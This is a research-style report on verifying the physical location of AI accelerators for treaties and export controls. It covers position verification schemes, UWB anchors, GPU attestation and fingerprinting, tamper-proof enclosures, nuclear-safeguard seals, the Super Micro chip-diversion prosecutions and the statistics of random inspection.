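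Chandran and colleagues mention that verifiers could get around the attack by giving every future prover tamper-proof hardware that can't be cloned. If only one chip holds the key, a device beside an anchor can't calculate the reply itself. It can only relay the challenge to the chip, which doesn't make the chip seem any closer. Verifiable multilateration then works again, as long as the chip doesn't give out its replies in advance.

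AI accelerators can hold such keys, so the theorem doesn't rule out verifying their positions. But it implies that if an operator can copy a chip's key, an inspector can't compensate by installing more anchors.

### Limited memory and quantum signals

Chandran and colleagues also found a way to verify positions without a secret key, by assuming cheaters have limited memory. In the simplest version, the claimed position is on a line between two verifiers. One broadcasts an enormous random string, and the other sends a short key timed to reach the claimed position at the same moment as the string. A device there can use the key to pick out the right parts of the string as it passes. A cheater nearer the first verifier sees the string before the key and can't store enough of it, while a cheater on the other side sees the string too late to reply on time.

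According to *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017), the security proofs also require that the cheats can't compute joint functions of their inputs. Even the limit on memory seems unrealistic here, because a data-centre operator has vast amounts of fast memory and a UWB radio sends too little data to fill it.

Quantum position verification relies on physics instead. A cheat can't copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single photon, so it can't both keep the photon and forward it to an accomplice. In a typical protocol, two verifiers send random challenges that reach the prover together. The challenges determine how the prover must measure its photon, and the prover immediately sends the result to both verifiers.

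This isn't unconditionally secure, because attackers who share enough entanglement (a quantum link between particles, prepared beforehand) can still defeat it. The practical aim is to make the attack require far more entanglement than an honest prover needs.

Three experiments have tested the idea over real distances. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, used faint laser pulses and hollow fibres in which light travels at nearly its speed in a vacuum. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, used a test on entangled photons that doesn't require the verifiers to trust the quantum equipment. They ran the experiment at NIST, which announced the result in November. Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*,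 designed a protocol that still works when many photons get lost on the way, and built it from commercial parts.

| Experiment | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers 2 km apart | Position to within 75 m |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | Position to within a stretch of about 79 m, after 2 to 4 minutes |
| Kon and colleagues | Prover about 60 m away | Prover within 58 m of one verifier and 65 m of the other, after 22 minutes of data |

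In the NIST experiment, an honest prover passed 224 of 232 runs of a version designed for attackers with no entanglement, and 102 of 103 runs of a version designed for attackers with a little. The chance of accepting a cheat was at most 1 in 2⁶⁴. However, the second version allowed for only about 1/250 of the entanglement that the experiment's own photon source produced. Kavuri and colleagues describe an attack that would break the tested version using two pairs of particles as entangled as the source's. They proved that longer challenges would protect against stronger attackers, but haven't yet tested this. Kon and colleagues assumed that attackers treat each round separately, and accepted a 1% chance of being fooled.

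Practical use may be more than ten years away, according to *科学家利用量子纠缠特性首次完成位置验证* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio. For now, the equipment is much less precise than UWB. A more basic limitation for chip verification is that these protocols show only that *some* device at the claimed place performed a quantum measurement, so an operator could leave the quantum equipment in the declared hall and move the accelerators elsewhere.

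### Trusting the anchors

Every method in this section depends on knowing where the verifiers are. Even Kavuri and colleagues, who don't trust their own photon source, assume known laboratory positions, accurate timing and physical security.

Suppose somebody moves all three anchors in the example hall 4 metres to the left, but the inspector's floor plan still shows them in their old places. The tag at (5, 12) is now 15 metres from A, 17 from B and 15 from C. On the inspector's plan, those distances put the tag at (9, 12), the false position that distance bounding was supposed to rule out, even though the tag is working properly and every measurement is correct.

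The verifier also has to trust the anchors' keys. Anyone with an anchor's key can report a false distance in its name, including one that is too short.

In verifiable multilateration, each anchor times a round trip on its own clock, so the anchors don't need to be closely synchronised. Many commercial UWB systems instead compare when one signal from a tag reaches different anchors, which requires a common time scale. Nozomi Networks' *UWB Real Time Locating Systems* (2022) explains that the anchors' clocks usually disagree, so a central server corrects for the differences using timing messages from a reference anchor. An error in those messages can shift the position of every tag. The Hacker News (2022) reported that Nozomi's researchers had found flaws in such systems that let an attacker on the network alter location data without interfering with the radio signal.

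Satellite positioning can't prove where the anchors are, because a civilian receiver can't reliably tell real satellite signals from a stronger imitation. Interference is also common. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. Military GPS signals use codes that are meant to prevent imitation, but even a genuine satellite fix gives only the receiver's position, and the operator could place the receiver away from the anchors.

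An inspector could survey the anchors in person instead of relying on satellite positioning. The anchors could then keep measuring the distances between them, which would reveal if one had moved relative to the others. To detect whether someone had moved the whole set together, the inspector would need a reference point outside it, such as a landmark server that the operator doesn't control.

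## Tying the radio to the accelerator

Even if an inspector can trust every anchor, UWB only measures the distance to a UWB radio, and no data-centre accelerator appears to contain one. Nvidia told the hardware news site Wccftech that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. IAPS notes that locating a chip from nearby radio transmitters would typically require at least an antenna on the die (the silicon that holds the chip's circuits), where space is already scarce.

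With existing accelerators, the radio would have to be in a separate tag. If the tag stays in the declared rack while the accelerator goes abroad, every measured distance to the tag will still be correct.

Nobody appears to have published a method for tying a UWB tag to an AI accelerator, but researchers have developed techniques for other purposes that might form parts of one. The table compares three approaches, which an inspector could combine.

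| Approach | What it can show | Hardware needed | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag with a tamper-evident seal | Nobody has taken the tag off the server since the last inspection | A tag and a seal for each server | Every removal leaves a visible trace, and the right chip is still inside the server |
| Secure enclosure | The chip and the key that answers for it are still in the same unopened package | An enclosure, usually with sensors, and a small secure processor | Nobody can open the package without destroying the key, and the right parts went in |
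| Wired identity check | A chip with the right key answered through the tag's cable | A data link from the tag to the server, and a key inside the chip | Nobody has copied the key, and the cable leads to a chip in the same server |

### How a chip proves its identity

A serial number is weak evidence because an operator can copy a label onto another machine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming the chip's identity by attestation, in which the chip signs a statement with a secret key held inside it. Attestation works only if the chip is switched on.

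Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already prove their identity. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of their security, each GPU has a unique identity key fused into its hardware and a certificate that authenticates the key.

1. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, to produce an attestation key.
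2. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge.
3. The GPU writes a report that includes the challenge and signs it with the private half of the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public half. It also checks a chain of five certificates, which links the attestation key to the GPU's identity key and finally to Nvidia.

The challenge shows that the report is new, so an operator can't resend one that the GPU signed last month. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key. On the Blackwell servers in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party also checks a signed report from the server's main processor showing what software the machine loaded.

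A valid signature shows that something with the GPU's key answered the challenge, but not where it was. Timing the answer doesn't help much at the scale of a server hall. If the exchange takes one millisecond, the signer could be up to 150 km away.

In a wired check, the tag would answer the anchors' radio challenges within nanoseconds and request a signed report from the accelerator over a cable. But the cable could lead to a nearby computer that forwards the request to an accelerator in another city and returns the genuine report. This is a relay attack on the cable instead of the radio link. The anchors would measure the tag's distance correctly and the signature would be valid, even though the accelerator was somewhere else.

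A distance bound applies only to the part that produces the fast reply. If the tag produces it, the accelerator could be anywhere. The bound would also cover the accelerator if a circuit inside it produced the reply. This would hold even with a long cable between the accelerator and the antenna, because extra cable can only delay the reply. Ordinary attestation is far too slow to serve as the fast reply.

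### If somebody extracts the key

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting the private key as the main security problem for chips that attest to their location. A device in the declared hall that had a copy of the key would defeat both distance bounding and multilateration.

Extracting a key from a modern GPU is difficult. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. An attacker would need highly specialised tools. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) lists focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools, and adds that Nvidia did not design its attestation system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

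Every GPU has its own key, so an operator hiding 2,000 accelerators would have to extract 2,000 keys. That would be a serious obstacle if each extraction took weeks in a laboratory. A flaw that revealed keys without opening the chip would be much worse for verification, because the same method could work on every GPU of that design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws of this sort in the secure parts of high-performance processors, where security competes with other priorities.

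### Recognising the physical chip

Tee and Happel want to avoid depending on a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, which a suitable program can turn into a fingerprint.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it read, which shows when it got its turn. The order varies from one GPU to another. A number called a seed determines which threads take part in the race and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

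Before the chips go on sale, somebody would run the program on each one with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. To check a chip later, the verifier would send one of those seeds that it hadn't used before and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. If each chip had only one fingerprint, an operator could record it once and keep resending it after moving the chip.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud rental service. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two by finding the closest match.

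| Fingerprints used for each check | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

All 24 GPUs were the same model, so the test addressed the harder problem of telling identical products apart. But a data centre has far more GPUs. If the single-run error rate stayed the same in a hall of 10,000 accelerators, each round of checks would misidentify about 120 of them. Paired runs produced no errors, but even that result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150 misidentified accelerators per round. Tee and Happel expect that a larger population would require more fingerprints per chip.

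The test also used only the 24 registered GPUs, so the program just had to pick the closest match for each fingerprint. An inspector would also need to know how often an unregistered GPU could pass for a registered one, which requires a cut-off for how close a match has to be.

Tee and Happel list other open questions. Nobody has shown that the fingerprints remain stable after transport or power cycles, or across different temperatures. Somebody might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an operator who had learned to defeat the known ones would still risk failing the next check.

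### Different models and identical ones

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) also report 100% accuracy, but for an easier task. Their program measures how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. Together, these delays form a map that depends partly on the chip's layout.

Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs and used two of them for this test, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They took a delay profile from each of the two GPUs' 358 processing units and matched every profile to the correct GPU. However, the GPUs are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so counting the units would be enough to tell them apart. The researchers adjusted the data so that differences in average speed couldn't explain the result. They acknowledge that the test still doesn't show that the method can distinguish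 two GPUs of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim.

The evidence on stability is stronger. An RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, and the median variation in a unit's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average. The maps also differed between generations of chips. The units in an H200 fell into two groups of 66, each with faster access to a different part of the memory. Those in a newer B200 fell into two groups of 74, while an older V100 showed no such split. This difference could expose a cloud company that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100.

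*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint that identifies a GPU's model but not the individual GPU, because it is based on tiny rounding errors that are the same on every GPU of that model. The method is meant to detect work moved to a different type of GPU, and it deliberately allows moves to an identical one. A treaty inspector couldn't accept that, because one accelerator could then produce the fingerprint expected from several others of the same model.

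In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two L40s. Their average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across processing units was quite different, with a correlation of only 0.63. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time. Alpay and Başaran caution that two GPUs can't show how distinctive the patterns would be in a large population.

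They think the pattern probably comes from both manufacturing variation and which units are switched off. An L40 has 144 processing units, 142 of them active. There are only 10,296 ways to choose the two inactive units, so that choice alone could not give every chip in a large population a unique fingerprint.

Fingerprints protect against some proxies. As Alpay and Alpay argue, a nearby GPU that answers in place of the registered one will have the wrong map. But a nearby computer could forward the program to the real GPU far away and return its fingerprint. To rule that out, the verifier has to time the reply, but fingerprinting is slow. Each of Tee and Happel's runs took about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a radio signal to travel to the Moon and back.

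The verifier could subtract the expected running time, but any error in that figure would make the distance less certain. Tee and Happel warn that an operator might speed up the program, for example by overclocking the GPU. Finishing 1% early would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of more than 4,000 km. A fingerprint could replace the key in a wired check, but the inspector would still need some physical way to keep the tag and the accelerator together.

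### Enclosures that protect the key

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a small "guarantee processor". Its main purpose is to let states prove claims about how they use their chips, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the details. FlexHEG could also verify location using distance to trusted landmarks, but the design doesn't include UWB.

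The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, and signs statements about what the accelerator does. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of all secrets, including the signing key. The enclosure could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses.

If such a package also contained the circuit that answers the UWB anchors, a distance bound would apply to the whole package. The inspector could then conclude that the accelerator was nearby, provided that nobody had defeated the package's enclosure.

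Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to build the enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it, so it probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, but somebody has to inspect it. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts immediately. It might have a fine mesh of wires in its walls and measure the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if a tool breaks through. Its sensors need a battery to keep working when the operator cuts the power.

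An enclosure could also generate its key from its own physical properties, a technique called a physically unclonable function (PUF). For example, the electronics inside could measure small variations in the wire mesh and calculate the key from them. A hole in the mesh would change the measurements, so the key would be lost even without a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) contrasts this with the more common PUFs based on memory cells, which don't protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

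PUF enclosures have weaknesses too. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and an attacker might be able to read it there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Arslan, who considers PUFs a potential way to identify chips but thinks their security and feasibility need more study.

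Heat makes all these designs harder to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, roughly as much as a small electric heater, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without letting tools in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

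The enclosure could be as small as one chip or as large as a rack. Larger ones are easier to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator, but they contain more parts that can fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would need a GPU replaced about every three years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the rack when one fails.

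A metal enclosure would also block the radio, so the antenna would have to be outside it or behind an opening that lets UWB through. Some secure data centres may allow neither. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for radio shielding in the building and shielded racks for systems that process the most closely protected AI models. This shielding is meant to stop signals from leaking out, so a working UWB antenna on each accelerator would conflict with it.

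Petrie and Aarne are cautious about how much protection enclosures can provide. When they were writing, four products on the market had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

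That cost could decide whether enclosures are useful for a treaty. A state might not bother to hide thousands of accelerators if hiding each one cost $100,000, but it probably would at $100 each. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures good enough for verification if nobody could tamper with a large number of them undetected.

The inspector must also trust what happened before the enclosure was closed. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be able to monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors. An enclosure fitted to an existing accelerator needs additional checks because the chip has already left the factory, but it would be available sooner than built-in protection. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of such an enclosure in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection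 would take roughly four to eight years to replace the older ones in frontier AI development.

### Tags and seals in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to know that a radio tag is still attached to the object it was issued for, in a plant that belongs to the state they are inspecting.

Uranium enrichment plants process uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which they store and transport in large metal cylinders. In *Remote Monitoring and Tracking of UF6 Cylinders*, Nekoogar and Dowla (2007) proposed attaching a UWB tag to each cylinder. Experts at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already recommended assessing "smart tags" for this purpose. Three years after their proposal, Nekoogar and Dowla tested the accuracy of commercial UWB tags at Livermore.

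They objected that ordinary radio tags work poorly around metal and transmit in narrow frequency bands, where an adversary can easily detect and jam the signal. UWB pulses are harder to detect.

Livermore's laboratory prototype, the UTag, was about the size of a US quarter and had no battery, drawing its power from the reader's radio signal. Nekoogar and Dowla gave its range as up to 20 metres and estimated that it would cost less than a dollar to make, but included no test figures in the paper. To find a particular cylinder, the reader would send a code that only one tag recognised, and that tag would reply with its own code.

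Nekoogar and Dowla's proposal dealt with the radio link but did not explain what would stop somebody from copying a tag's code or moving the tag to another cylinder. A UWB tag on a server would have the same problem.

Dirac Solutions' *Ultra-secure RF Tags for Safeguards and Security* (2015) describes a later project, focused on security, in which the company developed tags with Livermore for the US Department of Energy. The requirements included strong authentication, so that inspectors would not monitor a counterfeit tag instead of the real object, and a tag that would destroy itself if somebody tampered with it.

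The new tag worked at 915 MHz, in one of the narrow bands that Nekoogar and Dowla had wanted to avoid, with an antenna designed for metal surfaces. The reader sent a random message every second, and the tag had to answer using AES encryption. A spring-loaded pin on the back rested against the object. If somebody pulled the tag off, a blade that Dirac Solutions called a "miniature guillotine" cut through the chip.

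Encryption reduced the distance at which the reader could detect the tag from about 60 metres to 4.6 metres, which was the distance the IAEA required. The tag had no battery, so it had to run the encryption on power it collected from the reader. A tag on a server could use the server's power supply instead.

Dirac Solutions lists relay attacks among the threats that encryption should prevent. Encryption alone can't stop a relay, and its report doesn't mention measuring the signal's time of flight. A tag for AI accelerators would need both a secure attachment and secure distance measurement. Livermore's 2007 design had a radio suited to measuring distance but no secure attachment, and the 2015 tag had only the attachment.

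The company also built a version with a fibre-optic seal. Such seals pass light through a loop of fibre that runs through the object's fastenings, and cutting the fibre interrupts the light. The tag checked the seal continuously and reported its state in encrypted messages. This would suit remote monitoring better than a seal that inspectors must examine in person, because a broken fibre would raise an alarm between visits.

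Dirac Solutions reports that Livermore tested the tamper-proof tags successfully in Nevada. But Dirac developed the tags, had fully assembled only five by the end of the project, and doesn't report how many times anyone tried to defeat them. It estimates that mass-produced tags would cost a few hundred dollars each, which is small compared with the price of an AI accelerator.

The IAEA has used tamper-evident seals on nuclear materials for decades, and inspectors check them during visits to see whether anyone has moved or used the material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls these seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspections of AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne think seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, partly because most data centres already have cameras. They say some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but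 they expect that breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to do unnoticed.

Whether that is true depends on how many seals the inspectors examine and how reliably they spot tampering. Suppose an operator has tampered with 100 of 10,000 seals and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise every tampered seal they examine, the operator has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. If they recognise only half, the chance rises to 22%. An operator who tampers with only ten seals will probably escape in either case.

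Servers are also harder to seal than cylinders. A seal on the outside of a server shows that the tag is still attached to the case, but technicians replace the accelerators inside when they fail. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff in a hall of 10,000 accelerators would swap about 45 a year. Each replacement would be a legitimate reason to break a seal, and inspectors would have to confirm which chip came out, which one went in, and where the old one went.

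## When the operator controls the building

A good seal and a well-protected key make it harder to separate a tag from its accelerator, but the operator still owns the room where the tag and accelerator are kept. It decides when the power is on, where the steel partitions go, what runs through the cable ducts and who may come in. It can stop a chip from responding simply by switching off the rack and saying the shutdown is for maintenance.

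The table separates four situations. It assumes that the radio link, the seal and the key all work as intended.

| Situation | What the anchors record | Can ranging detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A declared chip has left the hall | No reply, or a distance that is too long | Yes, if silence counts as a failed check |
| A declared chip is in the hall but silent | No reply | It detects the silence, but can't tell this chip from a missing one |
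| Somebody has moved or tampered with the anchors | Possibly nothing unusual | Only if the anchors' distances from one another have changed |
| The operator never declared the chip | Nothing | No |

### Replica servers and staged tours

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send Nvidia-based servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China within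 a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors allege that the men fooled the manufacturer's auditors by setting out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection, after Sun and another broker put labels and serial-number stickers on them. A summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), dates that inspection to December 2025. It also says that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space.

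Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too.

A UWB tag that peels off as easily as a sticker would not have helped, because somebody could have moved it to a replica along with the serial number. Requesting a signed reply from the chip inside can distinguish a real server from a replica only if the real server would be switched on, and these replicas were in boxes in a warehouse, where a real server would have been off too. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should test whether equipment works, check labels for tampering, and compare the credentials of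 the people they meet with a list sent beforehand. One defendant had allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Prosecutors in Taiwan described a simpler deception in August 2026, when they charged nine people over exports of Super Micro servers. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that orders of more than eight such servers require a site visit by company staff. Prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took unsuspecting colleagues to a data centre and hid the fact that the buyer had never leased enough space there. The manager then reported the inspection as complete, according to The Next Web (2026). 74 of the servers reached China, and the authorities stopped another 56.

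The data centre also lacked the electricity and bandwidth for the 130 servers on order, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Each server contained eight Nvidia B300 chips, which draw more than 1,000 watts each, so the chips alone would need over a megawatt. Even without counting the servers, an inspector who had asked about the site's power supply would have had good reason to doubt the order.

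UWB ranging also depends on an initial visit, because someone has to survey the anchors and record which tag belongs to which chip. Prosecutors in both cases allege that insiders helped mislead the inspectors. If insiders do the same during the initial visit, every later measurement will match a false record.

### Data centres that empty after an inspection

In a talk on AI regulation, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Foster (2025) said that Nvidia had inspected a new data centre in Singapore and found nothing wrong, but that it was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. He called such instances "famous" but did not name the company inspected or give a date. No independent report of the site appears to exist.

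In early 2025, Singapore officials raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying documents to hide that Nvidia chips officially bound for Malaysia were going to China, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office to the Commerce Secretary (2026). At the time, Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" (Fortune, 2025). Neither the letter nor the Fortune report mentions an emptied data centre.

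A December 2025 report in The Information does resemble Foster's story. Citing unnamed sources, it said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips first installed in data centres in other countries. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), server companies inspected the sites, and smugglers then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters" and thought the idea far-fetched, though it follows up any tip. The public evidence for this kind of evasion is therefore one congressman's account and claims from anonymous sources.

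If someone does remove the chips, permanent anchors would be better at catching that than any other kind of cheating. An inspection shows only what was in the hall that day. Anchors that query every chip once an hour would lose contact when somebody unplugged the servers, and the inspector could know the same day. Detecting the removal would not bring the chips back. Foster says the same of his own location scheme and wants chips to need a licence that expires every few months, so that stolen ones eventually stop working.

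### Why silence has to count against the operator

If the inspector acts only when a measured distance is wrong, an operator could remove any number of chips without failing a check. A chip in another country gives a distance that is too long if the operator relays the anchor's messages to it, but gives no distance if the operator doesn't.

The inspector can't tell from the ranging data why a chip is silent. An anchor can't distinguish between a dead power supply, a closed steel door, a jammed signal and an empty slot, and the operator controls most of the possible causes. If the operator still has the chip, it can produce it much more easily than the inspector can, so it makes sense to put the burden on the operator.

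There is a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where a state's refusal to cooperate can be presumed to indicate a real violation, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They add that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. This seems better suited to silent chips, because nobody would have to prove where a chip had gone.

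Chips that are still in the hall will sometimes fail to answer, so an agreement would need to tolerate some silent chips. But an operator could then remove that many chips without exceeding the limit. In a hall of 10,000 accelerators, a 1% tolerance would let the operator remove 100. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 45 chips would fail there in a year. If each took a week to replace, only about one would be out of service at a time, on average. Planned maintenance and badly placed tags would add to that, perhaps by a lot. Nobody seems to have measured how often chips that are present in a real server hall would fail to answer a UWB anchor.

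A deadline for silent chips would leave less room for abuse than a generous allowance. Avellar and Grunewald propose a deadline for chips that an inspector asks to see, with an investigation or on-site inspection if a chip doesn't arrive in time. A similar rule could require the operator of a silent chip to switch it on or show it to somebody within a day or two. This would also protect honest operators if an outsider jammed their signals.

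### What 300 random checks can find

Physical checks are expensive, so inspectors will usually have to sample. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a chip picked at random is present with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 random picks all land on chips that are present is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed for 95% is roughly 3 divided by the share that is missing.

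| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of chips in a hall hardly affects how well a sample detects a given percentage of missing chips, unless the sample is a large part of the total. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million chips as on 10,000. But if 1% are missing, that is 10,000 chips in the larger hall and 100 in the smaller one. An inspector might find the larger loss intolerable but decide the smaller one isn't worth a diplomatic incident.

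The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The inspector chooses the chips at random from a complete list, and the operator learns the choice too late to prepare.
- A missing chip always fails the check. If a device with a copied key answers for it, the inspector could test all 10,000 chips and find nothing.
- A chip that is present always passes, or the inspector can resolve each failure afterwards.
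- The missing chips stay missing while the checks are going on.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. If 1% of honest chips are unreachable on inspection day, an honest hall also has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, so the first failure doesn't prove cheating. The evidence is what the operator can show the inspector about the three or so chips that didn't answer.

The timing of checks matters as much as their number. Suppose 1% of the chips are away for one week in every four. An inspector who does all 300 checks on one random day has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right week, so the chance of catching the operator falls to 24%. Spreading the same 300 checks at random over the four weeks raises it to 53%, because each check then has a 0.25% chance of finding a chip absent (1 − 0.9975³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53). Both figures would be lower if the operator could guess when the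 checks were coming.

UWB anchors can check every tag instead of a sample, because one more measurement takes almost no time. Querying 10,000 tags every hour means reaching fewer than three a second. Sampling is for checks that can't be done by radio, such as whether the accelerator is still inside the server that the tag is attached to.

### When the anchors are in the operator's hands

All 300 checks might also depend on the same few anchors. If somebody has tampered with those anchors, all the results are wrong, and taking more readings doesn't help.

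No published study appears to have tested how reliable UWB anchors would be in a building controlled by a hostile operator. The closest discussion concerns landmark servers, the trusted computers that time replies over a network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who gains control of one can falsify the measured times directly, without interfering with the traffic. An anchor on a server-hall ceiling is more exposed than a landmark server in somebody else's building, because the operator's staff are in the room with it every day.

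Foster proposes putting a "trusted sentinel module" in each data centre to send every GPU a cryptographic challenge. A signed reply within 10 microseconds would show that the GPU was no more than about a mile away. He describes the module as "a hunk of electronics that you trust and you know where it is", and suggests that a locked-down iPhone might do, with its position known from satellites. An iPhone would be cheap, but satellite positioning is unreliable indoors and easy to fake, so the inspector would still need another way to confirm where the module was.

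The anchors can detect when one of them moves relative to the others, but the move may be innocent. An operator might have to move an anchor because a new row of cabinets blocks its line of sight. Someone the inspector trusts would have to survey the anchor again after each move.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the cameras they leave behind, which the IAEA puts in containers that reveal tampering. For remote video checks on AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who interferes with a camera is recorded. The same cameras could watch the anchors. They would show someone climbing up to reach an anchor, but not someone altering its software from another room.

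### What other measures add

Avellar and Grunewald expect that every method of checking a chip's location can be evaded, and they recommend using several. A cheap remote check would run all the time, video inspections would follow up anything odd, and site visits would be kept for the riskiest cases. UWB could be that remote check in a hall that already has anchors.

**Unannounced inspections** give the operator less time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the replicas were put in place before a visit the men knew was coming. Inspectors on site can open a server, test it and ask for a signed reply while they watch. Such visits are slow and expensive, and BIS, the agency that runs US export controls, has few people to make them. Each visit also shows where the chips are only on that day.

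With **random return requests**, the inspector names a chip by its serial number instead of visiting the site, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be highly effective for export controls and would add little to the number of chips that data centres replace anyway. How much it would add depends on how widely the inspector spreads the requests. Three hundred returns a year from one hall of 10,000 chips would be nearly seven times its normal replacements, but 300 from a million exported chips would be a small addition. The odds of catching a 1% loss would be the same in both cases, though the inspector would learn little about any particular site from the wider sample.

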